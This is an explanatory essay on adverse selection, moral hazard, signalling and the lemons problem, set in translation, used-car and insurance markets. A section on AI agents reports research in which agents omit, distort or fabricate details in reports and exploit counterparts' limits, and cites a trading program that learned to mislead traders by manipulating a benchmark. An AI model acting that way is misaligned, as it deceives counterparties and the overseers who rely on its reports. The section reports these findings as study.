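# Adverse selection, moral hazard and the market for lemons among people and AI agents

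## What it means for one party to know more than another

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows or can see something relevant to it that the other does not know or cannot see. A seller usually knows the goods better than a buyer does. A borrower knows better than the bank whether they will repay the loan, and a patient can hardly judge whether the doctor took enough care. Economists developed a general theory of such situations from the 1970s on, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded its economics prize to three of them, George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, for that work.

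The theory explains how trades that would benefit both sides can fail to happen, and how poor goods can push good ones out of a market, even though nobody wants either result. Its founders had people and firms in mind. Software has since begun to buy, sell and bargain, and researchers are asking whether the same failures occur when it does.

### A translation job

A shop owner needs a Finnish version of a product manual and cannot read Finnish. Half of the translators she might hire are excellent and half are poor. An excellent translation is worth $500 to her and a poor one $200. Excellent translators will not take the job for less than $400, because other clients pay them that much, while poor ones will take it for $100. Hiring either kind creates a gain from trade of $100, the difference between what the work is worth to her and the least the translator would accept, so ideally both kinds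 would find work.

Whether the owner and the translator trade depends on "who knows what when", as Autor (2004) puts it in his lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*. If both sides can see the translator's quality, excellent work sells for between $400 and $500 and poor work for between $100 and $200. If neither side can see it, they can still trade. An average translation is worth $350 to the owner and an average translator expects to earn $250 elsewhere, so they can settle on $300. Akerlof (1970) also found in *The Market for "Lemons"* that equal ignorance does not stop trade.

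The problem arises when only the translator knows the quality of the work. The owner will pay at most $350 for a translator picked at random, and excellent translators decline at that fee. Anyone who accepts is therefore a poor translator, and once the owner works this out, she will pay no more than $200. The market is then in equilibrium, meaning that no party could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. Quality here is hidden information, a fact that one party knows before the deal and the other cannot observe. It leads to adverse selection, in which the terms on offer attract mostly the people one would least like to deal with. If at least two thirds of the translators were excellent, this would not have to happen, because an average translation would be worth $400 or more and everyone could stay in the market.

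Losing the best translators can also drive out others. Suppose there is also a middling grade of translator, worth $350 to the owner and unwilling to work for less than $300, and the three grades are equally common. The average translation is worth $350, which is too little to keep the excellent translators. Without them the average drops to $275, which is too little for the middling ones, so only the poor ones remain. Economists call this step-by-step exit unravelling. In a lemons market, named after American slang for a bad car, buyers pay for average quality, the better sellers leave, and the average falls again. Adverse selection is the broader term, because an offer can attract the wrong people without starting a downward spiral in the price.

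In many real deals, though, every party has only partial knowledge. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) contrasts Akerlof's car seller, who knows the car's quality for certain, with oil companies bidding for a plot of land, each of which may have only its own geologists' assessment to go on.

### After the handshake

Now suppose the owner knows that her translator is excellent, and they agree on a flat fee of $450. She cannot see whether the translator, after finishing the draft, spends an evening checking the technical terms. The evening costs the translator $60. It raises the chance that no customer complains from 60 to 90 per cent, and a complaint costs the shop $300, so the check is worth $90 to the owner. The check should happen, but on a flat fee it doesn't, because the translator would bear the whole cost and the owner would get the whole benefit.

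The skipped evening is a hidden action, a choice that one party makes after the deal and the other cannot observe. Moral hazard is the name for what follows: a party acts against the other's interest because the action is hidden and someone else bears the cost. The owner, who delegates, is the principal, and the translator is the hired party. (Economists call the hired party "the agent", a usage that has nothing to do with AI agents.)

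The owner cannot simply judge by results because, as Arrow (1984) explained in *The Economics of Agency*, the outcome depends only partly on the action. A careful translator still draws a complaint one time in ten, and a careless one avoids complaints more often than not. A bonus of at least $200 for a complaint-free manual helps, because care raises the chance of earning it by 30 percentage points, and 30 per cent of $200 covers the $60 evening. However, a careful translator sometimes loses the bonus through bad luck. Even having a good idea of what the agent did may not help the principal. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* counts an action as hidden if a court could not verify it, since a contract cannot usefully make payment depend on something nobody can prove.

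All these terms are used in different ways. Arrow noted that "moral hazard" and "adverse selection" came from insurance, where fire cover makes people less careful and can even reward arson, and that the terms strictly apply only to special cases. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, emphasizes whether the parties sign a contract before or after one of them comes to know more.

### Proving quality, and finding it out

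An excellent translator who loses the job at $350 would like to prove her worth, but saying she is excellent doesn't help because a poor translator can say the same for free. Rasmusen therefore distinguishes a message, which costs nothing, from a signal, which is a costly action. A test piece could serve as a signal if it takes an excellent translator $40 worth of time and a poor one $320 worth. If the owner pays $450 to anyone who hands in a good piece and $150 to everyone else, the excellent translator clears $410 after subtracting the value of her time, and takes the job. The poor translator would clear only $130 by passing the test, so she settles for $150.

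This is signalling: the informed party takes a costly step that a worse type would not find worth copying. It works because the step costs the worse type more. If the test cost everyone $40, everyone would take it. The outcome is a separating equilibrium, in which good and bad types reveal themselves by making different choices. In a pooling equilibrium they look the same, as when more than two thirds of translators are excellent and all of them work for one fee.

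The owner can also move first. In what economists call screening, the uninformed party offers a test or a menu of terms that leads the types to sort themselves. She might offer a choice between a non-refundable $150 and $480 with $400 to be repaid if a Finnish customer finds serious errors. If such errors turn up in 5 per cent of excellent translations and 90 per cent of poor ones, the refundable contract is worth $460 on average to an excellent translator and $120 to a poor one, so the excellent translator chooses it and the poor one takes the $150.

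When sellers can prove quality for free and buyers trust the proof, the lemons problem reverses, and sellers of good items reveal their quality instead of leaving the market. Autor illustrates this with paintings. The owners of the best paintings get them appraised, which lowers what buyers will pay for unappraised ones, so the owners of the next best paintings get appraisals too. This continues until only the owner of the worst painting has nothing to gain from an appraisal.

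### A lie, a cut corner and an honest mistake

Suppose the translated manual is full of errors. The translator may have lied about how good her Finnish was, she may have had the skill but skipped the checking, or she may have sincerely believed that her Finnish was good enough. The owner, who hears only from angry customers, can't tell these cases apart, but they need different remedies. A penalty for knowingly false claims deters a liar but not a translator who believes her own claim. A bonus gives a skilled translator a reason to check her work, but it doesn't give an unskilled one the skill she lacks. A test helps with an honest mistake because the translator, as well as the owner, learns how good her Finnish is.

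An honest mistake may become dishonest if one party later learns the truth and hides it. Rasmusen describes an employment deal in which neither side knows the worker's ability at first. The worker discovers it on the job and can then hide it from the employer.

Adverse selection does not require anyone to lie. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defines it partly by the opportunity it gives an informed party to misrepresent itself, which puts too much weight on deceit. In the translation market, the excellent translators leave even if the poor ones only accept the offer and keep quiet. Deceit makes matters worse, and Akerlof considered the loss of the honest business it drives away a greater cost than the swindle itself.

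### What "emergent" means

In the shrinking market, the owner offered what an average translation was worth to her, and the excellent translators took better-paid work. Each responded sensibly to what they could see, but together they missed a $100 gain on every excellent translation that nobody commissioned. This kind of failure is emergent, meaning that it follows from the parties' separate responses though no one chose it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) use the word similarly in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, for population-wide patterns that arise from purely local interactions without a central institution arranging them.

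When buyers judge quality by the market average, a single good seller can do little to raise the price they offer. As Akerlof observed, all sellers then share most of the reward for one seller's good quality. With moral hazard, a seller does choose to cut corners. Buyers then come to expect this and offer less to careful and careless sellers alike, which nobody chose.

### Software that trades

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions on someone's behalf. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The model proposes a step, such as a search or an order, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished.

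To trade, an agent also needs a way to pay. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Wallet, for a limited group of US subscribers in November 2026. According to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA i Kanadzie*, the user stores a card once, the agent finds the goods and prepares the order, and the user confirms the items, the amount and the card before each payment. Google's version uses a shared standard that lets agents, shops and payment firms exchange orders. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from its site.

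The fraud-prevention company Accertify, whose figures appear in COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, found that around Black Friday AI agents placed orders at 55 per cent of the retailers it studied but made well under 1 per cent of purchases. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agent activity to grow into a layer of the economy where agents deal with each other at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. A wallet that asks for a fingerprint before every purchase still keeps a person directly overseeing each one.

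Agents also delegate to other agents. Typically, a supervising agent splits up a task, hands out the parts and combines the answers. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why the agents below it end up with private information. Each can take in only a limited amount of text, and the supervisor does not see what the others have read. A model's behavior is hard to predict from its internal numbers. The supervisor may also see only part of the reasoning behind an answer, or none of it. They add that this private information does no harm as long as the reports are truthful and everyone's goals agree.

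The parties' goals do not always agree. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran simulations in which agents competed, bargained and passed work along. They distinguish an agent that omits, distorts or fabricates details in a report from one that exploits what it knows about a counterpart's limits to push for a better price, which requires no false statement. Across the competitive settings, warning the agents or telling them to behave fairly was often not enough to prevent exploitation when the rules of the environment left it profitable.

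### Traders that have read the textbook

Language models have very probably been trained on Akerlof's paper and the textbooks that explain it, which complicates experiments of this kind. If a simulated market fails as Akerlof predicted, the cause might be the agents' incentives, or the models might be reproducing a result from their training data.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to an earlier experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues. In that experiment, paired agents earned points for choosing the same word, and whole populations settled on a shared one. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up looked familiar. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many predicted how the game would end.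 The problem can also arise with people. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached the textbook equilibrium more often than others did.

Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that every model they asked misidentified the game as a two-player one, so recall could hardly explain agreement across a population. They added that small committed groups could overturn a word the population had settled on, which a memorised script would not allow. The reply is fairly convincing for that game, where no word is the right answer. It carries over badly to markets, since a lemons market has a famous answer that models might recall. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of money and the other accepts or refuses, most models said they had based their choices on the published literature.

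Still, AI agents that know the theory may not act on it. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, reran classic experiments with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that markets of AI agents approached equilibrium more slowly than markets of people, or never reached it. Whether an AI seller is recalling what it learned or working out a strategy afresh makes no difference to a customer who loses money to it, but it matters a good deal for predicting what agents will do in a market that no textbook describes.

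### Why better AI may not be the cure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists information asymmetry as one of seven risk factors in systems of many AI agents. It can hinder agents that share a goal, if they cannot pass on enough information in time, and it can turn diverging interests into open conflict. Bargaining can fail, for example, when a party that does not know the other's limit risks refusal to seek a better price. According to the paper, such failures stem from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general advances in AI may not remove them by default.

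The same reasoning applies to the translation job. Even if everyone involved were far cleverer, the poor translator would still gain by keeping quiet, and the owner would still have no grounds for believing the excellent one. Greater skill can even make the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues cite a trading program, trained to maximise profit, that learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark.

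Their phrase "by default" allows for exceptions. Capability does help when it lets a party uncover the hidden fact. For example, an AI buyer that reads Finnish could check the manual itself. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that AI agents, being made of code, might be able to disclose private facts more easily than people can in a form the other side can verify, or only on agreed conditions.

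## Used cars: how hidden quality stops good trades

Akerlof explained the lemons problem with used cars because that market is concrete and easy to follow. A car that has just left the showroom sells for much less than a new one. Akerlof attributed this to hidden quality rather than to the pleasure of owning something new, the usual explanation. Nobody knows whether a new car is a lemon, but after driving it for a while the owner has a fair idea. Buyers do not, so good used cars and lemons sell for the same price. That price has to be lower than the price of a new car, because otherwise anyone with a lemon could sell it and buy a new car that would probably be better. The owner of a good used car is therefore locked in, because selling it would bring in less than it is worth, and less even than the value of a new car that might be a lemon.

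### A market with no workable price

In Akerlof's model, each car has a quality q between 0 and 2, with all values equally common. A car is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer. If buyers could see q and had enough money, every car would be sold, and each sale would leave both sides better off. But buyers know only the price and the average quality of the cars on offer at that price.

At any price p up to 2, owners offer the cars that are worth p or less to them, which are the cars with q between 0 and p. Since quality is spread evenly, the average car on offer has a quality of p/2, and a buyer values it at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. This is less than p, so nobody buys. Raising the price above 2 doesn't help either, because every car is already on offer and the average one is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

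At a price of 2, for example, all the cars are on offer and the average one is worth 1.5 to a buyer. If the price drops to 1.5, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth 1.125 to a buyer. If the price drops again to 1.125, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw too, and that value falls to about 0.84. After each cut, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of the new price to a buyer, so the price keeps falling until it reaches zero and no cars are traded. The lost gain from trade is 0.5q on each car, or half a unit on average.

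Trade returns once buyers value quality at least twice as much as sellers do. If a car of quality q is worth kq to a buyer, the average car on offer at price p is worth kp/2 to them, which is at least p when k is 2 or more. Every car can then sell at a price of 2.

This switch from no trade to full trade depends on the worst cars being worth nothing. Wilson (2008), in *Adverse Selection*, looked at cars with qualities spread evenly from 1 to 5. At a price of 3, owners offer only the cars with qualities from 1 to 3. The average quality of these cars is 2, so buyers, who value a car of quality q at 1.5q, will pay exactly 3, and half the cars sell. Each sale creates a gain of 0.5q, so the cars that go unsold are the ones that would bring the largest gains.

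### Good cars and lemons

The market can fail with only two kinds of car, just as it did with two kinds of translator. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. If a share g of the cars are good, a buyer who can't tell them apart values a random car at $5,000 + $7,000g. Owners of good cars want at least $10,000, so they sell only if g is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

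Now imagine a town with 100 cars that could be sold, 60 of them good. The average car is worth $9,200 to a buyer, and at that price all 60 owners of good cars keep them. That leaves only the 40 lemons, for which buyers will pay no more than $5,000. The lemons sell for between $4,000 and $5,000, which creates a total gain of $40,000. The 60 sales that don't happen would have created another $120,000.

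If 80 of the 100 cars were good, the average car would be worth $10,600 and all of them could sell. Hidden quality would still benefit owners of lemons at the expense of owners of good cars. The owner of a good car would get at most $10,600, though an informed buyer would pay up to $12,000, and the owner of a lemon would get more than twice what any informed buyer would pay. With only two kinds of car, any unravelling stops after one step, because only lemons are left once the good cars are withdrawn.

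### Bad money and bad cars

Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If a coin with little silver buys as much as a full-weight coin, people spend the bad coin and keep the good one, and soon only bad coins circulate. Bad cars likewise drive out good ones because both sell at the same price.

Akerlof thought the comparison with Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, was instructive but incomplete. Good and bad cars sell at the same price because buyers can't tell them apart, so buyers who could inspect cars properly would pay more for the good ones. With coins, presumably both parties can already tell which is which, and good and bad ones trade at the same value because the exchange rate is even. Inspecting the coins more closely would change nothing as long as that rate stayed the same.

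### Who names the price

If the town with 80 good cars and 20 lemons has more buyers than cars, all the cars can sell at $10,600. But $5,000 also works as a market price, because owners of good cars don't want to sell at that price and buyers value lemons at exactly $5,000. A third possible price is $10,000, where owners of good cars don't mind whether they sell or not. If 50 of them sell, the average car sold is worth exactly $10,000 to buyers.

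Wilson's entry contains an example of the same kind with three market-clearing prices. Several prices can clear the market because owners of better cars are willing to sell when the price is higher, so demand can rise with the price. Buyers break even at all three prices, while some or all sellers do better at the higher ones. A market may therefore stay at the lemons price even though it has enough good cars to support a much higher one.

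In such a market, a minimum price can make everyone better off. Suppose there are only 60 buyers for the 100 cars. Supply then equals demand only at $5,000, and only lemons sell. If the law sets a minimum of $10,200, all 100 owners offer their cars and each has a 60 per cent chance of selling. Buyers get a car worth $10,600 on average, a gain of $400. The owner of a lemon can expect to gain $3,720 (60 per cent of $6,200) instead of $1,000, and the owner of a good car $120 instead of nothing.

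The outcome also depends on who sets the price. Wilson (1980), in *The Nature of Equilibrium in Markets with Adverse Selection*, compared markets where an auctioneer, the buyers or the sellers set it. With an auctioneer, there must be a single price that equates supply and demand. When buyers or sellers set prices, there may be several prices at once, with cars left unsold at some or all of them.

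If the 60 buyers named their own prices, for instance, they wouldn't need a legal minimum. They would offer slightly over $10,000, knowing that a lower offer would attract only lemons. If the sellers named the prices, lemons might sell at once for $5,000 while good cars were priced at $12,000 and sold only occasionally. The owner of a lemon could also ask $12,000, hoping to make $8,000 instead of a certain $1,000, but would gain nothing on average by doing this if cars at the high price sold no more than one time in eight. Owners of good cars can accept those odds because an unsold car is still worth $10,000 to them. Wilson acknowledged in the later entry that it isn't obvious how buyers and sellers would arrive at such an arrangement.

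It is also unclear how often a market has several possible prices. Rose (1993), in *Equilibrium and Adverse Selection*, showed that there is only one equilibrium price if quality follows a standard statistical distribution. Examples with two sharply different kinds of car may therefore make markets with several possible prices look more common than they are.

### When sellers learn more

If owners and buyers in the town with 60 good cars were equally ignorant of quality, all 100 cars could sell, just as trade continued among the equally ignorant translators. Once the owners can tell good cars from lemons, only 40 sell. However, Levin (2001) showed in *Information and the Market for Lemons* that trade does not always fall when sellers know more.

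Suppose that half of the good cars are sound, worth $6,000 to their owners and $8,000 to buyers, and the other half are superb, worth $14,000 to their owners and $16,000 to buyers. A good car is still worth an average of $10,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, so if the owners can't tell sound cars from superb ones, the 60 good cars stay off the market as before. If the owners learn to tell the difference, the 30 with sound cars will accept $6,000. The 40 lemons and 30 sound cars are worth an average of about $6,290 to buyers, so 70 cars sell instead of 40.

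When sellers are better informed, buyers are warier, since a car on offer is more likely to be one its owner wants to get rid of. But information also changes what sellers will accept, and whether trade grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger. According to Levin, sharing the sellers' private information with buyers by making it public always improves trade, provided that demand falls as the price rises. This condition doesn't always hold, since demand in Wilson's examples sometimes rises with the price.

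In *Lemonade from lemons*, Kartik and Zhong (2026) studied a seller who posts a price for a single object. They worked out all the ways the gains from trade could be divided, depending on what each side knows. In some cases the buyer gets the entire gain.

### Why the market exists at all

Americans bought about 16 million used cars from retailers and private sellers in 1986, according to figures in Genesove's *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (1993). The real market clearly did not vanish as the one in Akerlof's model does.

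One explanation is that people also sell cars for reasons unrelated to quality. Some like to drive a new car and sell the old one while it still runs well. Hendel and Lizzeri (1999), in *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets*, added a market for new cars to the theory and let consumers choose between new and used. In their model the used market never shuts down, and trade can be substantial even when sellers know much more than buyers. Adverse selection still causes unreliable brands to lose value faster and change hands less often than reliable ones.

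Money troubles are another innocent reason to sell. Blundell, Gu and colleagues estimate a model using records of every car and household in Denmark over nearly two decades (University of Copenhagen, 2026). In the model, households face income shocks and borrowing limits, and only sellers know the true condition of their cars. A buyer who knew a seller had just lost a job would have less reason to suspect the car.

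With these additions, the market need not collapse. Researchers should instead look for evidence that the cars people sell are worse on average than similar cars people keep, and that buyers can't tell the difference.

### Pickup trucks

The evidence from used vehicles is much weaker than the reputation of Akerlof's article would suggest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

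The economist Eric Bond published an early test in 1982. He lacked repair records for ordinary cars, so he used a 1977 US census survey of trucks to compare pickups bought new with pickups bought used. If people mostly sell lemons, the trucks bought used should need more maintenance. Bond found no significant difference and suggested that dealers' reputations and warranties had narrowed the gap in knowledge between buyers and sellers.

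Pratt and Hoffer used the same survey, with more than 13,000 trucks, and came to the opposite conclusion in 1984. As Hoffer and Pratt (1987) recount in *Used Vehicles, Lemons Markets, and Used Car Rules*, they compared trucks bought used within the past year with all the others, and found significantly higher maintenance spending on the recent purchases. Bond redid his analysis with some of their changes and again rejected the idea of a lemons market. However, Emons and Sheldon (2002) report in *The Market for Used Cars* that after allowing for age and mileage, he found no difference among trucks less than ten years old, but more frequent repairs among older trucks that had recently changed hands.

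Maintenance is an imperfect measure of quality. A new owner may spend money in the first year fixing up a truck of ordinary quality, which would make recent purchases look worse than they are. A later dissertation, *Lemons in the used car market*, compared cars of similar age and found that those bought used needed no more maintenance spending than those bought new. Its theory allows for this result, because when consumers can also lease cars or buy certified used ones, the cars that change hands may be better or worse than those that don't.

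Even clear evidence that people sell their worse cars would not prove that quality is hidden from buyers. Emons and Sheldon point out that buyers might know exactly what they are getting and accept a worse car because they mind the risk or the repairs less than the seller does.

### Ninety seconds at an auction

Genesove looked at prices instead of repairs. He gave the example of two people selling apples that look identical. One hates apples and has inherited an orchard, while the other loves apples and has few trees. The apple hater sells both good and bad apples, but the apple lover sells only bad ones, so buyers should pay more for the apple hater's.

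Some car dealers hold a franchise for new cars and also sell used ones. Their customers mostly want nearly new cars, so they sell other dealers many of the older cars they take in part exchange, including good ones. Dealers who sell only used cars have less reason to part with a good older car, because they can sell it to their own customers. An older car at a wholesale auction should therefore fetch more if it comes from a new-car dealer.

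Genesove went to an auction where bidders could learn very little about the cars. Before the sale they could look at the outside of a car, but the rules forbade them to open the doors or raise the hood. During the sale they could look inside and see the engine running, but only for about a minute and a half. They could not test-drive the car. An arbitrator dealt only with the worst deceptions, such as undeclared brake failure, and only if the buyer complained within an hour.

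In 1989 he surveyed dealers in the area, 83 of whom replied, and recorded the winning bids on 893 cars. The table shows the dealers' selling habits alongside the extra price that new-car dealers received, after adjusting for model, mileage and other recorded features.

| Model year | Trade-ins that new-car dealers sold wholesale | Trade-ins that used-car dealers sold wholesale | Price difference in favour of new-car dealers |
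|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 26% | 28% | 10% |
| 1987 | 29% | 25% | −8% |
| 1986 | 33% | 23% | −2% |
| 1985 | 43% | 27% | 4% |
| 1984 | 55% | 28% | 17% |

Only the difference for 1984 cars, about $400, is statistically significant. It shrinks to 14 per cent, and just misses the usual threshold for significance, when the calculation lets the value of a single previous owner vary with the car's age. Across all years, new-car dealers received 3 per cent more, which could easily be chance. The theory also predicted a higher price for their 1985 cars, but Genesove did not find one. In a joint test of the two years, results this favourable to the theory would occur 11 per cent of the time if there were no adverse selection, and he called the evidence weak.

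Genesove also found that cars with a single previous owner sold for 9 per cent more than other cars, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. He suggested that adverse selection among ordinary sellers might be the reason. When a car is put up for sale a second time, two owners have chosen to part with it.

### Inspections in Basle

Quality was easier to observe in the Swiss canton of Basle-City, where state inspectors examined every car at regular intervals and, in certain cases, when its owner sold it. Emons and Sheldon collected the results of 5,333 inspections of cars from 1985, made between 1985 and 1991. Inspectors found no defects in 75.1 per cent of cars at routine checks, 52.7 per cent of cars in private sales and 83.3 per cent of cars from dealers.

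Privately sold cars had also covered more kilometres. With mileage and engine type held equal, the estimates imply that these cars were still about 27 per cent less likely than routinely checked cars to be free of defects, while dealers' cars were about 10 per cent more likely. Emons and Sheldon think dealers probably check their cars and repair any faults before the inspection. The finding on private sales comes from only 165 inspections, but the gap is large.

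Emons and Sheldon then tested whether buyers were unaware of defects when they bought their cars. Someone who unknowingly buys a lemon will eventually discover the problem and may try to resell the car. If this happens often, the chance of resale should fall the longer an owner keeps a car, possibly after an initial rise, because fewer defects remain to be discovered. The study covered 1,161 periods of used-car ownership, 160 of which ended in a resale. The chance of resale did fall the longer people kept their cars, and better cars were less likely to be resold soon after purchase. They concluded that the lemons problem exists but does not appear to be widespread.

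### Do the weak effects count against the theory?

Akerlof expected markets to develop defences against hidden quality. His examples were guarantees, brand names, chains of hotels and restaurants, and licences for professions such as medicine. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere. He also thought merchants earn much of their living by recognising quality and vouching for it.

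A guarantee would work well in the town with good cars and lemons. The owner of a good car could ask $12,000 and promise to refund $7,000 if the car turned out to be a lemon. A lemon's owner who made the same promise would be left with $5,000, the price of a car sold openly as a lemon, and so would gain nothing. But the promise is worthless if the buyer can't prove that the car is a lemon or if the seller can't be made to pay. An inspection avoids both problems, and is worth buying as long as it costs less than the $2,000 gain from selling a good car.

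Real car markets have many such defences. In a US government survey that Genesove cites, a third of used cars bought from dealers came with a warranty. Hoffer and Pratt mention that Chevrolet dealers labelled their better used cars "OK" and Ford dealers called theirs "A-1". Researchers may find little adverse selection because these measures work. But that argument could explain away any failure to find an effect, so it needs evidence that hidden quality matters more where buyers have less protection.

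Some of the evidence shows this. In Basle, cars sold privately were worse than average and cars sold by dealers were better. Genesove cites a study of two Chicago auctions five miles apart, where prices were 3 per cent higher at the one whose arbitrator handled a wider range of complaints. Bond's findings on older trucks also fit, assuming most of their warranties had run out.

Other evidence supports the theory less clearly. The auction Genesove studied gave bidders little time and little protection, so adverse selection should have been easy to see, but he found it clearly in only one model year. Dealers may have relied on each other's reputations. Sellers normally had to be present for the bidding, but if a seller was busy elsewhere, the winning bidder could refuse the car after learning whose it was.

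Not every remedy works. Since 1972 Wisconsin has required dealers to tell buyers in writing about all significant defects that a reasonable check would reveal. Pratt and Hoffer compared maintenance spending by recent buyers of used pickups in Wisconsin with spending in Iowa, which required only a safety inspection at sale, and in Minnesota, which required neither inspection nor disclosure. Wisconsin's buyers spent slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The law may have revealed nothing useful, or the pickups may have had few hidden defects. Hoffer and Pratt also cite an argument that a disclosure law can make matters worse. If checking a car costs a dealer more than buyers will pay for the reassurance, dealers offer less for used cars, and owners of good ones keep them.

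On balance, the studies are evidence against a general collapse of the used-car market, but not against adverse selection, which appears among older vehicles and in private sales. They also measure only part of the loss from hidden quality, because when an inspection makes a sale possible, the data show no lemons effect even though the inspection used up some of the gain from trade.

Sometimes the remedy costs more than it is worth. Genesove considered whether the auction house he studied could inspect and certify the cars. Sellers would almost surely have to bring them in a few days early, and might lose a retail customer in the meantime. Dealers could also read the certificate and then trade privately outside the auction, leaving the auction house to pay for the inspection. Dealers were already using the auction to find partners for private deals.

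## Health insurance: who buys cover, and what people do once covered

Insurance customers often have a better idea than the insurer of how likely they are to claim, so the buyer has the advantage that the seller has in the used-car market. This matters because what a policy costs an insurer depends on who buys it. Cutler and Zeckhauser, in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, describe how people who expect high medical costs prefer generous health plans, while people who expect low costs choose more moderate ones.

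Insurance can also change what people do, because someone who no longer pays for treatment may seek more of it. Adverse selection and moral hazard therefore occur in the same market, and both leave an insurer with well-covered customers who claim a lot.

### One price for everyone

Suppose everyone in a town has wealth of 100 and would lose 64 if they fell ill. High-risk people fall ill with a probability of 0.5 and low-risk people with a probability of 0.25. Each person knows which kind they are, but insurers can't tell. Utility, or satisfaction, equals the square root of wealth, so losing 10 lowers utility more than gaining 10 raises it, and people will pay to avoid risk.

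Without insurance, a low-risk person ends up with 100 three times out of four and 36 otherwise. Her average utility is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, the same as from 81 for certain. She would therefore pay up to 19 for full cover, which costs an insurer 16 on average. A high-risk person has an average utility of 8, the same as from 64 for certain, so she would pay up to 36 for cover that costs 32.

Suppose covering a high-risk buyer costs an insurer 32 on average, covering a low-risk buyer costs 16, and low risks will pay at most 19 for full cover. If half the buyers are high risks and insurers sell only full cover at one price, the average cost is 24. Low risks won't pay that much, so they leave and the price rises to 32. This is the lemons problem with the roles reversed, because the buyers have the private information, and the customers who leave are the ones the insurer most wants to keep.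 Everyone stays only if high risks make up no more than 3 in 16 of the buyers, which keeps the average cost at 19 or less.

Real insurers also choose how much cover to sell. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models what happens when insurers compete on both price and amount of cover. In their model, each customer holds one policy and new insurers can enter freely. The market is in equilibrium when no policy on sale loses money and nobody could add another policy that would at least break even. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) contrasts this approach with Akerlof's very different way of modelling equilibrium.

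### Why a shared policy cannot last

If only 10 of every 100 buyers are high-risk, full cover for everyone costs an average of 17.6 per buyer, and both high-risk and low-risk buyers want it at that price.

A rival then offers a smaller policy that pays out 50 for a premium of 13. A low risk who buys it has 87 if she stays well and 73 if she falls ill, which she values as highly as a certain 83.4. The shared policy leaves her with 82.4, so she switches. A high risk values the smaller policy at 79.8, so he keeps the shared one. The rival makes a profit because its customers are all low risks, who cost it 12.5 each on average. The first insurer keeps the high risks, who each pay 17.6 and cost it 32 on average.

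When low-risk and high-risk customers buy the same policy, a rival insurer can always attract the low-risk customers alone by offering slightly less cover at a slightly lower premium. Low-risk customers are less likely to need the cover, so they will give up some of it for a smaller discount than high-risk customers would want. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that a pooling equilibrium, in which both groups buy the same policy, cannot exist in their model.

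### A menu that sorts the buyers

If there is an equilibrium, high and low risks must buy different policies, and competition drives the profit on each policy to zero. High risks get full cover for 32, which leaves them with 68 whatever happens. Low risks would like full cover for 16, but high risks would buy that policy too and the insurer would lose money. Insurers therefore have to reduce the cover in the low-risk policy until high risks no longer want it.

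A policy that pays out B costs B/4 if only low risks buy it. A high risk who took it would have 100 − B/4 when well and 36 + 3B/4 when ill. He stays with full cover as long as

½√(100 − B/4) + ½√(36 + 3B/4) ≤ √68.

The two sides are equal when B is about 10.5 and the premium about 2.63, which would leave him with 97.37 or 43.89. The square roots of these amounts, 9.868 and 6.625, average 8.246, which is also the square root of 68. The table shows the amount of certain wealth that each kind of customer would value as much as each arrangement.

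| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 64 | 81 |
| The menu | 68 | 82.0 |
| Full cover at the customer's own fair price | 68 | 84 |

The menu separates high risks from low risks, but low risks can insure only about a sixth of their loss. High risks gain nothing from this limit, since they would get the same policy if there were no low risks. Rothschild and Stiglitz pointed out that if high risks admitted they were high risks, low risks could have full cover and nobody would be worse off.

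The menu also depends on the rule of one policy per customer. A high-risk customer who could buy six of the small policies would have nearly full cover for less than 16. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought the rule realistic for at least some kinds of insurance, because many policies don't pay for losses that another policy already covers.

### When no menu lasts

When 10 of every 100 buyers are high risks, neither the menu nor the shared policy is stable. An insurer could offer everyone full cover for 17.8, slightly more than it costs. Low risks would be left with 82.2, compared with 82.0 from the menu, and high risks would be much better off. But once everyone has moved to that policy, a rival can attract the low risks with one that covers less. No set of policies lasts, so the market has no equilibrium.

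Full cover can undercut the menu in this way only if high risks make up less than about 12 per cent of buyers. If their share is h, full cover at cost leaves low risks with 84 − 16h, which is more than 82.03 only when h is below 0.123. Other offers can undercut the menu when the share is higher. A shared policy with partial cover can do so when high risks make up less than about 16.5 per cent of buyers.

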